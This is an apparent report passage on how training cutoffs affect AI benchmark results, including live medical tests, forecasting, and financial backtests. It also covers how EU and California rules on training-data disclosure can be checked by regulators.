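In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) use the same fallback for medical questions. They collect cases every week from four online communities where verified doctors answer questions, and had 2,756 cases when they tested 38 models. A second model grades each answer against a checklist based on the doctor's advice. Of the 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases from after their cutoff or release date than on all cases. The largest drop was about 4 points, for Kimi K2.

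This comparison understates the difference between old and new cases because the full set includes the later ones. The later cases also cover a different period for each model. For GPT-4o they start after October 2023, its reported cutoff, but for Baichuan-M3 they start after January 2026, which leaves only the newest cases. Ranking the models by these scores would compare results on different sets of cases.

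Yan and colleagues attribute the lower scores partly to contamination and partly to outdated knowledge. To study the second cause, they gave six models access to medical reference material for the cases from January 2026.

| Model | All cases | January 2026 | January 2026 with reference material |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 25.6% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
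| gpt-oss-120b | 25.0% | 23.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

When given the material for newer cases, Qwen3-14B recovered its whole loss and GPT-5.2 recovered about a seventh. This suggests that missing knowledge explains much of the drop for some models. The evidence would be stronger if Yan and colleagues had also provided the material for older cases, since the material might have raised those scores just as much. In medicine, a score on new cases thus measures both how well a model reasons and how out of date it is. Both affect patients, but a researcher who wants to measure reasoning alone would need to supply the recent knowledge.

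Another option is to use an outsider's estimate of the cutoff, as Gao and colleagues did for Qwen3.6 in RE-SEARCH. All the papers first appeared after August 31, 2025, and the table shows the time between that date and each model's cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff used | Source of the date | Gap before the first papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | June 2024 | Developer | 14 months |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | December 2024 | Outside audit | 8 months |
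| Gemma 4 31B | January 2025 | Developer | 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | May 2025 | Developer's legal disclosure | 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | Developer | 1 month |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | Developer | None |

The eight-month gap for Qwen3.6 may be too short, because it is counted from a cutoff estimated in Jia's HindsightBench audit, which placed Claude Haiku 4.5's cutoff nine months before the end of its training data. If the estimate for Qwen3.6 is off by as much, some of the papers could have been in its training data. An effective cutoff is usually earlier than the end of the training data, so it would have been safer to test only on papers published after the model's release.

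GPT-5.4 won the game by a wide margin and had no gap. But its guesses before asking any questions scored 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 10, below gpt-oss-120b's 2.8, so memorized papers are unlikely to explain its win. Gao and colleagues could have checked further by repeating the comparison on only the latest papers.

### What a late date cannot rule out

A task with a late date is new, but it may resemble older tasks. Jain and colleagues claim only that a model was not trained on the exact problem, and contest organizers reuse ideas. LiveBench includes logic puzzles generated by a program from a fixed pattern. Each puzzle is new, yet a developer can train a model on thousands of others made in the same way. A high score then shows that the model can solve that kind of puzzle, which may be all the evaluator wants to know, but it is weaker evidence of general reasoning.

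If a provider silently updates a model after its release, a task published after that release may have been in the new training data. Evaluators should test versions with fixed, dated names where providers offer them, and record the test date. Rerunning some old tasks can reveal a change, although small differences also occur by chance.

Testing a closed model can expose the tasks, because the evaluator has to send the questions to the model's provider, which may be able to use them in later training. LiveBench keeps its newest questions from the public, but the provider of every closed model on the leaderboard receives them during testing. The provider does not receive the answers, though its staff or another model could work them out. The risk that a model has already trained on a question is therefore lowest the first time an evaluator uses it.

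As with event probing, search must be off, because the solutions to a contest problem may be online within hours.

### Questions about the future

If an event has not happened yet, its outcome cannot be in any training data or on any web page. An evaluator who records a model's forecasts before the outcome is known therefore does not need to know the model's training cutoff. Search and silent updates can give the model newer information, but not the answer. ForecastBench and FutureX are two tests that keep adding questions about future events.

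The evaluator has to prove when the model made its forecasts, for example by publishing them before the event. Reliably forecasting a vote shows no particular skill if the result was already a formality when the question was asked. A model with newer training data also has an advantage, which the evaluator should mention before crediting the model with better judgment. Forecasts cannot be scored until the outcome is known, so a question about next year's inflation cannot help people who are deciding this year whether to use the model.

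Many tests that sound like forecasting ask about outcomes that are already public. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives models information about conference papers from 2021 to 2024 and asks them to predict which papers from 2025 will be cited most or win awards. The models have no internet access, so they cannot look up the outcomes, but the citation counts were collected in October 2025, and any model trained on later data may have seen them. Ye and colleagues partly address this by also asking about awards from the earlier years, to see how much the models rely on memory. Only their questions about next year's benchmark results were still open when they wrote the paper.

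This protection can partly extend to tests of other abilities. An evaluator who runs a model on contest problems as soon as the contest starts, before anyone has posted solutions, can be nearly certain the model has not seen a solution.

### Calculating a clean score from a cutoff range

For most closed models, the evaluator knows only a cutoff range. Suppose a developer gives no cutoff for a model it released on June 30, 2026. Event probing shows that the model can correctly answer questions about events up to March 31, so its training data ends between that date and the release. The evaluator has 300 tasks, 20 from each month from July 2025 to September 2026.

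| Tasks | Number | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the range (July 2025 to March 2026) | 180 | 144 | 80% |
| Inside the range (April to June 2026) | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| After the range (July to September 2026) | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| All | 300 | 222 | 74% |

The headline score is 74%, but the clean score, which counts only tasks from after the estimated cutoff range, is 60%. With 60 such tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 60), or about 12 points. The evaluator can claim that the model solved 60% of the tasks published after its release and would probably solve between 48% and 72% of similar tasks.

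The 74% is a poor measure of ability because it depends on how many old tasks are in the set. If the set had included another 540 old tasks, and the model had solved 80% of those too, the overall score would have risen to about 78% without any change in the model.

The scores before and after the range differ by 20 points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 34, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But without a control model, the evaluator cannot rule out that the newer tasks are harder, and so also cannot claim that contamination added 14 points to the score.

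The scores are also too imprecise to show where in the range the cutoff falls. If the model solved exactly 80% of tasks it had seen and 60% of those it had not, a score of 70% on tasks from inside the range would suggest that it had seen half of them, which would put the end of its training data in mid-May. But the 70% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the model could have seen almost all of the tasks or almost none.

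Uncertainty about the cutoff can determine whether the evidence supports a claim. For example, a customer may want a model that solves at least half of such tasks. A model with a true rate of 50% would solve 36 or more of 60 about 8% of the time, so the clean score is not quite enough to show that the model meets this standard. If the developer convincingly documents that the training data ended on March 31, the 60 tasks inside the range become usable. The clean score is then 78 out of 120, or 65%, with a margin of about 9 points, which puts the whole interval above 50%. A developer with a good model can therefore benefit from giving a precise date.

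Without that documentation, the evaluator can wait for more tasks. Measuring a score of 60% to within 5 points takes about 370 tasks, which would take a year and a half to collect at 20 new tasks a month. By then the developer may well have replaced the model.

### Backtests of past markets

In a backtest, the tester gives a model the information available on a past date, asks for a prediction or a trade, and compares the result with what happened next. Financial researchers use backtests because years of prices are available at once. The method works for a program that learns only from data up to the chosen date, but a language model may have been trained on text describing what followed.

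*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading systems, all running on GPT-4o, with shares from the NASDAQ-100 index. It compared results from the second and third quarters of 2021 with results from the third and fourth quarters of 2024, after the model's October 2023 cutoff. The market's return was almost the same in both periods, at 13.8% and 13.4%.

They measured performance partly by the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to risk:

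Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns.

A fall from 2.0 to 0.9, for instance, is a loss of 55%. After the cutoff, the five systems lost 51% to 62% of their Sharpe ratio and 50% to 72% of their total return.

The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is very uncertain. The study uses only one pair of periods, and six months is short for judging a trading system. Over about 126 trading days, the randomness of daily returns alone gives an annualized Sharpe ratio a standard error of roughly 1.4. The five systems are not five independent tests, because they use the same model, shares and dates. Two periods with equal market returns can also differ in which shares did well. Running a trading program with no language model over both periods would have helped to show how much harder 2024 was. The introduction also overstates the results by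 describing the returns as falling to "a statistical zero", since the systems kept between 28% and 50% of their earlier returns.

Li, Zeng and colleagues support their explanation with three other experiments. In the first, they asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 about 2,000 market facts from January 2022 to June 2023. Average accuracy ranged from 85% for individual share prices to 93% for the effects of news events. The 85% is surprisingly high, because the newer GPT-5 correctly answered only 59% of Qian and colleagues' multiple-choice questions about share prices. Li, Zeng and colleagues gave half credit for answers within 3% of the true price, and may have chosen better-known shares and dates.

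The second experiment altered the information given to the trading systems, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing the price history with random movements. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. One would expect this from a model that remembers the outcome, but also from one that ignores much of its input for other reasons.

The third experiment is the most direct, because the researchers controlled the training data. They trained two small open models on financial data from 2020 to 2022 and then tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 55% to 77% for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell by about a fifth on unseen data. Training on a period can therefore make a backtest of that period look much better while making the model worse at prediction.

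### Telling a model to forget

A simple remedy would be to tell the model to ignore everything after the chosen date. Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025). They prompted each model with an earlier cutoff and counted a success when its answer changed to fit that date.

The instruction worked in 82.5% of cases when the question asked directly about a later fact, such as who is president, and in 70.0% of cases for words whose meaning had changed. It worked in only 19.2% of cases when a later event affected the answer without appearing in the question. For example, with a 2018 cutoff, the correct answer for the year of the Tokyo Olympics is 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came after the cutoff. Many models still answered 2021.

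Most backtests are of this last kind. For example, a question about a company's share price does not mention the war or product launch that will move it. Models trained to reason at length did better on questions of this kind. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in about 71% of cases and OpenAI's o3 in about 51%.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the instruction in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*. They had the model restate its cutoff in a short sentence, recall relevant facts from before that date, and then answer. The table shows how often the models answered correctly for the earlier date on questions that involved a later event without mentioning it.

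| Model | Instruction alone | With "think step by step" | With both recall steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

The recall steps helped all three models, but the models still failed on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its success rate. Asai and colleagues suggest that working through a question leads a model to bring up the events it should ignore.

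Success rates also depend heavily on the questions. GPT-4o succeeded in 14% of cases with one of the instructions in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*. Asai and colleagues got 57% with the same instruction and a comparable measure, after keeping only questions that every model could answer correctly without a cutoff. A researcher cannot assume that a success rate from either paper applies to share prices.

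Asai and colleagues built a second test from 900 historical events. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a cutoff up to nine years before an event and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. The right answer was always no, and the model gave it 72% of the time with the instruction alone and 90% with both recall steps. On this test, thinking step by step helped, raising the score from 72% to 82%. But a model that answered no to everything would get a perfect score, so the test measures whether the model obeys the instruction more than whether it can reason from an earlier point in time.

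Even a fairly high success rate can leave a backtest badly inflated. Suppose a model's real forecasting accuracy is 55%, and the instruction works in 66.4% of cases, as for GPT-4o in the table. If the model remembers the right answer in all the other cases, its measured accuracy is

0.664 × 55% + 0.336 × 100% ≈ 70%.

The tester would mistake a model with hardly any forecasting skill for a good forecaster. This fits Qian and colleagues' finding that such an instruction barely changed GPT-5's accuracy.

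Li, Zeng and colleagues propose having the model write a trading program instead of choosing the trades itself. On data from after the cutoff, their version had a Sharpe ratio 1.4 times that of the best alternative. A program is easier to inspect than a model, but one written with hindsight can still favor the kinds of shares that later did well, so only its results after the cutoff are good evidence of ability.

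### What a claim should say about dates

A reader can judge a claim about a closed model's ability only if it comes with enough information about dates. An evaluator should report:

1. The exact version of the model, its release date, the day of the test, and whether search was off.
2. The reported cutoff, with its source and what it refers to, or a statement that the developer gives none.
3. The cutoff range, with the evidence for each end. If the evaluator used a single date instead, the report should name it and say whether it is a developer's date, a release date or an outside estimate.
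4. How the tasks got their dates, and whether earlier versions of them were public.
5. The number of tasks and the score before, inside and after the range, with a margin for the clean score.
6. Whether anyone had already sent the tasks to the model's provider.
7. For a comparison of models, the scores on tasks from after the latest of their cutoff ranges.

If the model "predicted" events that had already happened, the evaluator should call the test a backtest and report results for events after the estimated cutoff range separately. Telling the model to forget what happened does not ensure that its answers about earlier events are free of that knowledge.

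For the model in the worked example, a sound claim would read: "The version released on June 30, 2026 solved 36 of 60 tasks (60%, 95% interval 48% to 72%) that first appeared between July and September 2026. We tested it on October 1 with search off and had not previously sent the tasks to its provider. The developer has not disclosed a training cutoff. The model's answers reflect events up to March 31, so we excluded all tasks that first appeared before its release."

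## What regulators can check when they depend on developers' disclosures

An evaluator who distrusts a developer's cutoff can discard every task published before the model's release, but where the law requires developers to state when their data collection ended, a regulator has to judge whether the statement is complete and true. In the European Union, this is the responsibility of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

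### What the EU template asks about dates

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The summary must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, but not text that a model only retrieves while answering.

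| Part of the template | What the provider must give |
|---|---|
| Training data as a whole | The latest month in which it collected or obtained data, and whether the model keeps training on new data after that |
| Large public datasets | Name and link; approximate collection dates only if there is no link |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
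| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description; collection period optional |
| Pages the provider crawled itself | First and last month of collection |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which of its services |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it, with links to their summaries where available |

The first entry matters most for dating a model because it sets an upper bound. A text has to be written before anyone can collect it, so if a provider truthfully gives July 2026 as its latest collection date, nothing in the training data is newer than that month. The newest item may be much older, since the company could have been collecting old books in July.

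Event probing gives a lower bound on the cutoff. If a model can answer questions about events in May whose answers it could not have guessed, and the developer's summary truthfully gives July, the data end date lies between May and July. Without the summary, the upper bound would be the release date, which can be months later.

Regulators can check the stated latest date against some of the other entries. A crawl that ran until September, for example, would contradict a latest date of July. But the template doesn't ask for the dates of licensed data, which can include current news, so some of the newest text may also be the least documented.

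Providers don't have to say how much of the data comes from any period in the template either. A reader who sees July 2026 can't tell whether the developer collected a trillion tokens that month or a few thousand. For text, the provider only ticks one of three size ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes these broad ranges for leaving too much ambiguity. The Commission also lets providers limit some information to what is practicable to obtain, and it gives the period of data collection as an example.

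A date that was correct when published can also become outdated. If a provider trains a released model on further data that changes the content of its training-data summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is materially significant. After a minor change, the published date may lag behind the model by up to six months. The summary for a modified version may cover only the added data and link to the original model's summary, so a reader has to check both and use the later date.

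Providers must publish the summary by the day they put a model on the EU market. For models already on the market before August 2, 2025, they have until August 2, 2027, and the European Commission lets them leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 belong to this older group. The dataset *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* notes that providers post the summaries on their own sites and that there is no single registry.

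### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, lists three: it can demand documentation under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. A provider that breaks the rules on summaries risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

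The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers who had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

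Virkkunen did not name the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not answering.

The AI Office can get more information than the public summary contains. The Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation on where their training data came from and how they selected it, and to hand it over on request. To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access to it through its API or other technical means, including source code. A regulator could also ask a provider in which month it last collected data for each stage of training, since incorrect or misleading answers can lead to fines.

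The Commission says that, in supervising the summaries, the AI Office will not assess them work by work or check whether a provider used specific content. This should still allow questions about public events, because they test whether a model can answer correctly, not which article the information came from. Membership inference on a particular news article comes much closer to the kind of check the Commission has ruled out. Both points are interpretations, since the notice does not address tests of dates.

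### How researchers graded the summaries

The most thorough outside review of the summaries comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and from Mozilla. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the method, and the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* gives the scoring rules:

1. Split the template into its separate pieces of information and write questions about each, such as whether the provider gives contact details. There are 242 questions, 46 of them about crawled data.
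2. Give each question a weight from 1 to 25, depending on its importance.
3. Add up two scores. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness covers whether people can find it and understand it.
4. Turn each score into a percentage of the maximum and then into a grade. An A+ takes 95%, a C+ 60%, a C 50% and a D+ 40%. Anything below 25% is an F.

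The number of summaries has grown quickly. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. By December, all three had published at least one.

| Date | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| January 12, 2026 | 5 | No count |
| August 7, 2026 | 39 | 20 |
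| December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The August figures come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the December figures come from the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. The figures in both columns rose partly because developers kept releasing models.

The count of 46 is preliminary, and some may turn out not to be violations. For instance, the lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it acknowledges that OpenAI might not need a separate one if Sol builds on Luna. The researchers may also have missed some summaries, since they found several only by accident. Google has 14 of the 46 models. The list also includes Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss, two models whose training cutoffs outsiders have often tried to estimate.

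By December, the lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
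| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Only six summaries got an A or A+ for transparency, all from European developers. Twenty-seven got a D+ or worse for usefulness, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

The grades measure how well a developer has filled in the form. The researchers have no access to the training data, so they reasonably assume that an entry is correct unless the summary contradicts itself. But this means a developer would lose points for hedging about the right month and none for clearly stating the wrong one, so a good grade is no evidence that the date is true.

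Some of the lab's criticisms involve dates. In August, most providers that named Common Crawl as a source did not say which version they used. Each version was collected over a known period, so naming it would show which web pages the developer could have used and when Common Crawl collected them.

The researchers also object to the phrase "some data was collected up to" a given date, which they attribute to Anthropic. They argue that such vague language seems informative but is legally incomplete and misleading.

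The template's date field should provide an upper bound, as "We collected the last of our data in July 2026" would. With the word "some", "Some data was collected up to July 2026" means only that collection was still going on in July, and other data could be from August. Anthropic may well have meant that its sources ended at different times and that July was the latest, in which case deleting "some" would make the answer usable.

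### What California asks for

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, also requires developers to disclose dates. For generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, they must publish a high-level summary of the training datasets that includes the period in which they collected the data, a notice if collection is continuing, and the dates they first used the datasets.

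The date a dataset was first used would be valuable if the dataset was complete by then, because nothing in it could be newer. But developers often add to their datasets. A developer can also state that it has collected data since 2019 and is still collecting, and no test could disprove that. The single month disclosed under EU rules is easier to check. AB 2013 does not specify how precise the dates must be and has no penalty of its own.

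In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) discusses the EU and California laws together and argues that lists of a dataset's contents leave out the practices, standards and reasons that shape it. Cutoff dates are a small example. A developer that reports an April cutoff has already decided whether examples its staff wrote in June count as training data, and readers usually cannot see that decision.

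### DeepSeek-V4: May 2025 or July 2025?

DeepSeek's V4 models show how hard it is to compare a disclosure with an outside measurement. Gao and colleagues report that DeepSeek's training-content summary says the company collected some of the data no later than about May 2025. They compare this with Jia's audit, which put the effective cutoff of V4-Flash at July 2025. The two dates appear to conflict because data that ended in May could not cover events in July.

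Whether they really do depends on how one reads the sentence.

| Reading of the statement | Could the model have data from July 2025? | Conflict with the audit |
|---|---|---|
| The limit applies to some of the data, and other data may be newer | Yes | No |
| The pretraining data ended in about May, and the statement leaves out post-training | Yes | No |
| All the data ended in about May | No | Yes, unless the audit's date is about two months too late |

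No measurement could contradict DeepSeek's sentence on the first, literal reading, because almost every current language model has some data from before May 2025. The third reading is the one the template calls for, and the only one a test could refute.

The audit's record suggests that an estimate two months too late would be unusual. Most of Jia's estimates were earlier than the developer's date, and the only late one was late by one month. If the estimate for V4-Flash is also too early, the training data run beyond July and the gap is wider. How a provider runs the model also seems to have little effect on the estimate. When Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B at three levels of numerical precision, its measured cutoff moved by no more than a month.

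Only seven of the estimates can be compared with a developer's date, and "about May" could mean June. Jia's rule also counts a month if at least 3 of 20 answers give an outcome, even a wrong one, so guesses can change the estimated cutoff.

As a rough calculation, suppose V4-Flash's data ended in May 2025 and the model invents an outcome in 5% of its answers about any later month. Each later month has about a 7.5% chance of passing by luck, with at least three invented outcomes in 20 answers. Jia tested 13 later months, so at least one would pass by luck about 64% of the time. But the last month to pass would be June or July only about 6% of the time, and would more often be a later month.

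Random guessing at a constant rate therefore poorly explains a date so close to May. More likely, the training data included some text from the summer, or the model guesses more often about months just after its data ends than about distant ones.

The audit is a good reason to question DeepSeek, but it does not show that DeepSeek made a false statement. A regulator could settle most of the matter cheaply:

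1. Ask DeepSeek for the latest month of collection across all training stages, without "some" or "about".
2. Ask whether the answer applies to V4-Flash, V4-Pro or both. The AI Accountability Lab lists one summary for DeepSeek-V4, and a provider may share a summary between models only if its content would be identical for each.
3. Put unguessable questions about June, July and August 2025 to V4-Flash, with search off.
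4. Measure how well the model predicts news from each of those months, compared with a model whose cutoff is known.

The last step is possible because DeepSeek releases the V4 weights. For a closed model, the regulator would need the developer's help. DeepSeek's V4 model card lists publicly available internet text as one of two main kinds of pretraining data, so an ordinary crawl could easily have brought news from the summer into V4's training data.

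The summary has also been hard to find. In August 2026, four months after V4 Pro's release, the AI Accountability Lab could find only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December, it had also graded summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent.

### Tests that can refute a date but never confirm it

Suppose a developer reports that all its training data ended in March 2026. If the model, without search, correctly answers a series of questions about April's news whose answers can't be guessed, the report is wrong. Failing to answer them would not show that the report is right, because the model might have been trained on April data that has nothing to do with the news, such as solutions to programming problems.

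The same tests cannot show that a reported cutoff is too late. If a developer reports June and the model seems to know nothing after January, the developer can reply, often correctly, that little about the spring had yet appeared on the web.

A disclosed cutoff that is too early is usually more harmful than one that is too late, which mainly makes a model look more up to date than it is. A cutoff that is too early makes more test questions look as if they came after the training data, which can inflate claims about ability. It could also hide the fact that a developer kept copying a publisher's articles after the publisher had objected. Outside tests can catch a cutoff that is too early, but only if there is enough later data to show in the model's answers. The tests would probably miss a few web pages with the answers to a well-known test.

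Casper and colleagues doubt that ordinary access is enough for any serious audit. Jia cites their argument and adds that measurements made through ordinary access can change with details of how a provider runs the model. A regulator that relies on such a test should first have the provider record those details and keep them constant.

### Stronger checks and what they cost

A regulator with legal powers could ask for more than answers. The table compares four options.

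| Option | What it would prove | What it would leave open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities for supplied texts | That the model learned from text up to a certain month, even if it declines to answer questions about it | Whether small amounts of newer data exist | Little computation; the developer has to open a restricted function |
| Searchable index of the training data | That a given text is in the data, or is absent from the index | Whether the index is complete | Storage, legal risk and exposure of the developer's data choices |
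| Inspection on site | What the developer's files and logs show about collection dates | Whether the developer showed everything | Expert staff, time and secure facilities |
| Cryptographic proof of training data | That the data existed by a certain date and that the developer trained the model on them | Brief use of other data, unless the regulator checks nearly all of the training | Preparation before training, and much repeated computation |

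Token probabilities would be the cheapest disclosure to use. Scoring the first 512 tokens of 500 news articles from each of 24 months would take about 6.1 million tokens, which would cost about $60 even at $10 per million. With these probabilities, regulators could compare the model's scores on dated news, a method that currently works only on models with open weights. Post-training can still disturb the results, as it does for gpt-oss-20b.

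The regulator could search an index of the training data for names and phrases that did not exist before a certain day. Such an index is practical to store. A common design stores every token along with a pointer to a position in the text. With three bytes for the token and six for the pointer, 10 trillion tokens need about 90 terabytes, which fits on a handful of hard disks. But the developer builds the index, and could leave out a dataset by accident or on purpose. To check for omissions, the regulator could compare the index with some of the latest events the model can describe. If the model can describe a storm in July that appears nowhere in the index, the index is missing some of the training data.

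On-site inspection would give access to crawl logs, purchase records and the settings of each training run. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, and such a team could check dates along with everything else. Reading the data is no substitute for the logs. If a share s of the documents is newer than the stated date, an inspector who draws n documents at random finds at least one of the late ones with probability

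1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one late document, an inspector has to check the dates of about 3/s documents, where s is the share that are late. That is about 30,000 documents if one in 10,000 is late, and about 3 million if one in a million is. Software can sort that many by collection date, but this works only if the developer recorded the dates and nobody has changed them.

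A cryptographic hash could set an upper bound on a model's training cutoff without relying on the developer's word, which no outside test can do. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and the code does not reveal the file's content. If a developer publishes a hash of its complete training set on April 1, 2026, a training set that matches the hash contains nothing written after that date, because nobody can compute the hash of text that does not exist yet.

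The developer then has to show that it trained the model on that set and on nothing else. One way would work like this:

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at 1,000 evenly spaced points and publishes a hash of each copy.
2. Afterward, the regulator picks some of the intervals between these points at random.
3. It repeats the training for each chosen interval, starting from the saved copy and using only the data that the developer had committed to.
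4. It checks that the result matches the next saved copy, with a small tolerance because chips do not repeat such calculations exactly.

The amount of training the regulator has to repeat depends on how widely the developer used other data. If the developer did so in 100 of the 1,000 intervals, the regulator has a 95% chance of catching it by repeating about 30 intervals, or 3% of the training. For the same chance, the regulator has to repeat about 260 intervals if the developer used other data in only 10, and 950 if it did so in only one. A regulator would therefore probably miss a few late documents added during one short stretch of training.

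The regulator would also have to confirm that the final copy is the model that customers use, and each stage of post-training would need its own proof. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a developer carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data used, but they multiply the amount of computation many times over. These methods can help with existing models only if the developers published hashes before training them.

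### The case for secrecy

Developers have real reasons not to open their training data. How a company chooses and filters data is a large part of what distinguishes its models, and a searchable index would show competitors its methods. Agreements with publishers may be confidential, and the data can include personal information. Someone who knows which sites a company crawls, and when, could plant misleading pages there for the next model to learn from. A detailed list of sources also makes it easier to sue the company, which gives copyright holders a reason to want it disclosed.

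xAI took this argument to court in December 2025, when it sued California over AB 2013 and claimed, among other things, that the law forces it to give up trade secrets. The European Commission has accepted part of the argument. It designed the template to keep the exact mix of sources and the methods of selection private, and it requires the least detail about licensed data.

The argument is much weaker for a single cutoff date. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish cutoffs for their newest models, which suggests that the month is not a valuable secret. A separate date for every source would reveal more, such as when a company signed a licensing deal or began a training run. Developers could give those dates to the AI Office in confidence, which would keep them from competitors unless a leak or later lawsuit exposed them.

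Developers could also answer a clearer question with very little effort. Martino Lena proposes a public list of the choices behind companies' safety claims. Providers would have to disclose these choices but could make them however they liked. The same idea could work for cutoffs. The AI Office could have each provider state whether its latest date includes post-training, licensed data, user data and synthetic text, and replace "some data" with one month that covers everything. Outsiders still could not confirm that month, but they would have a definite statement to test.
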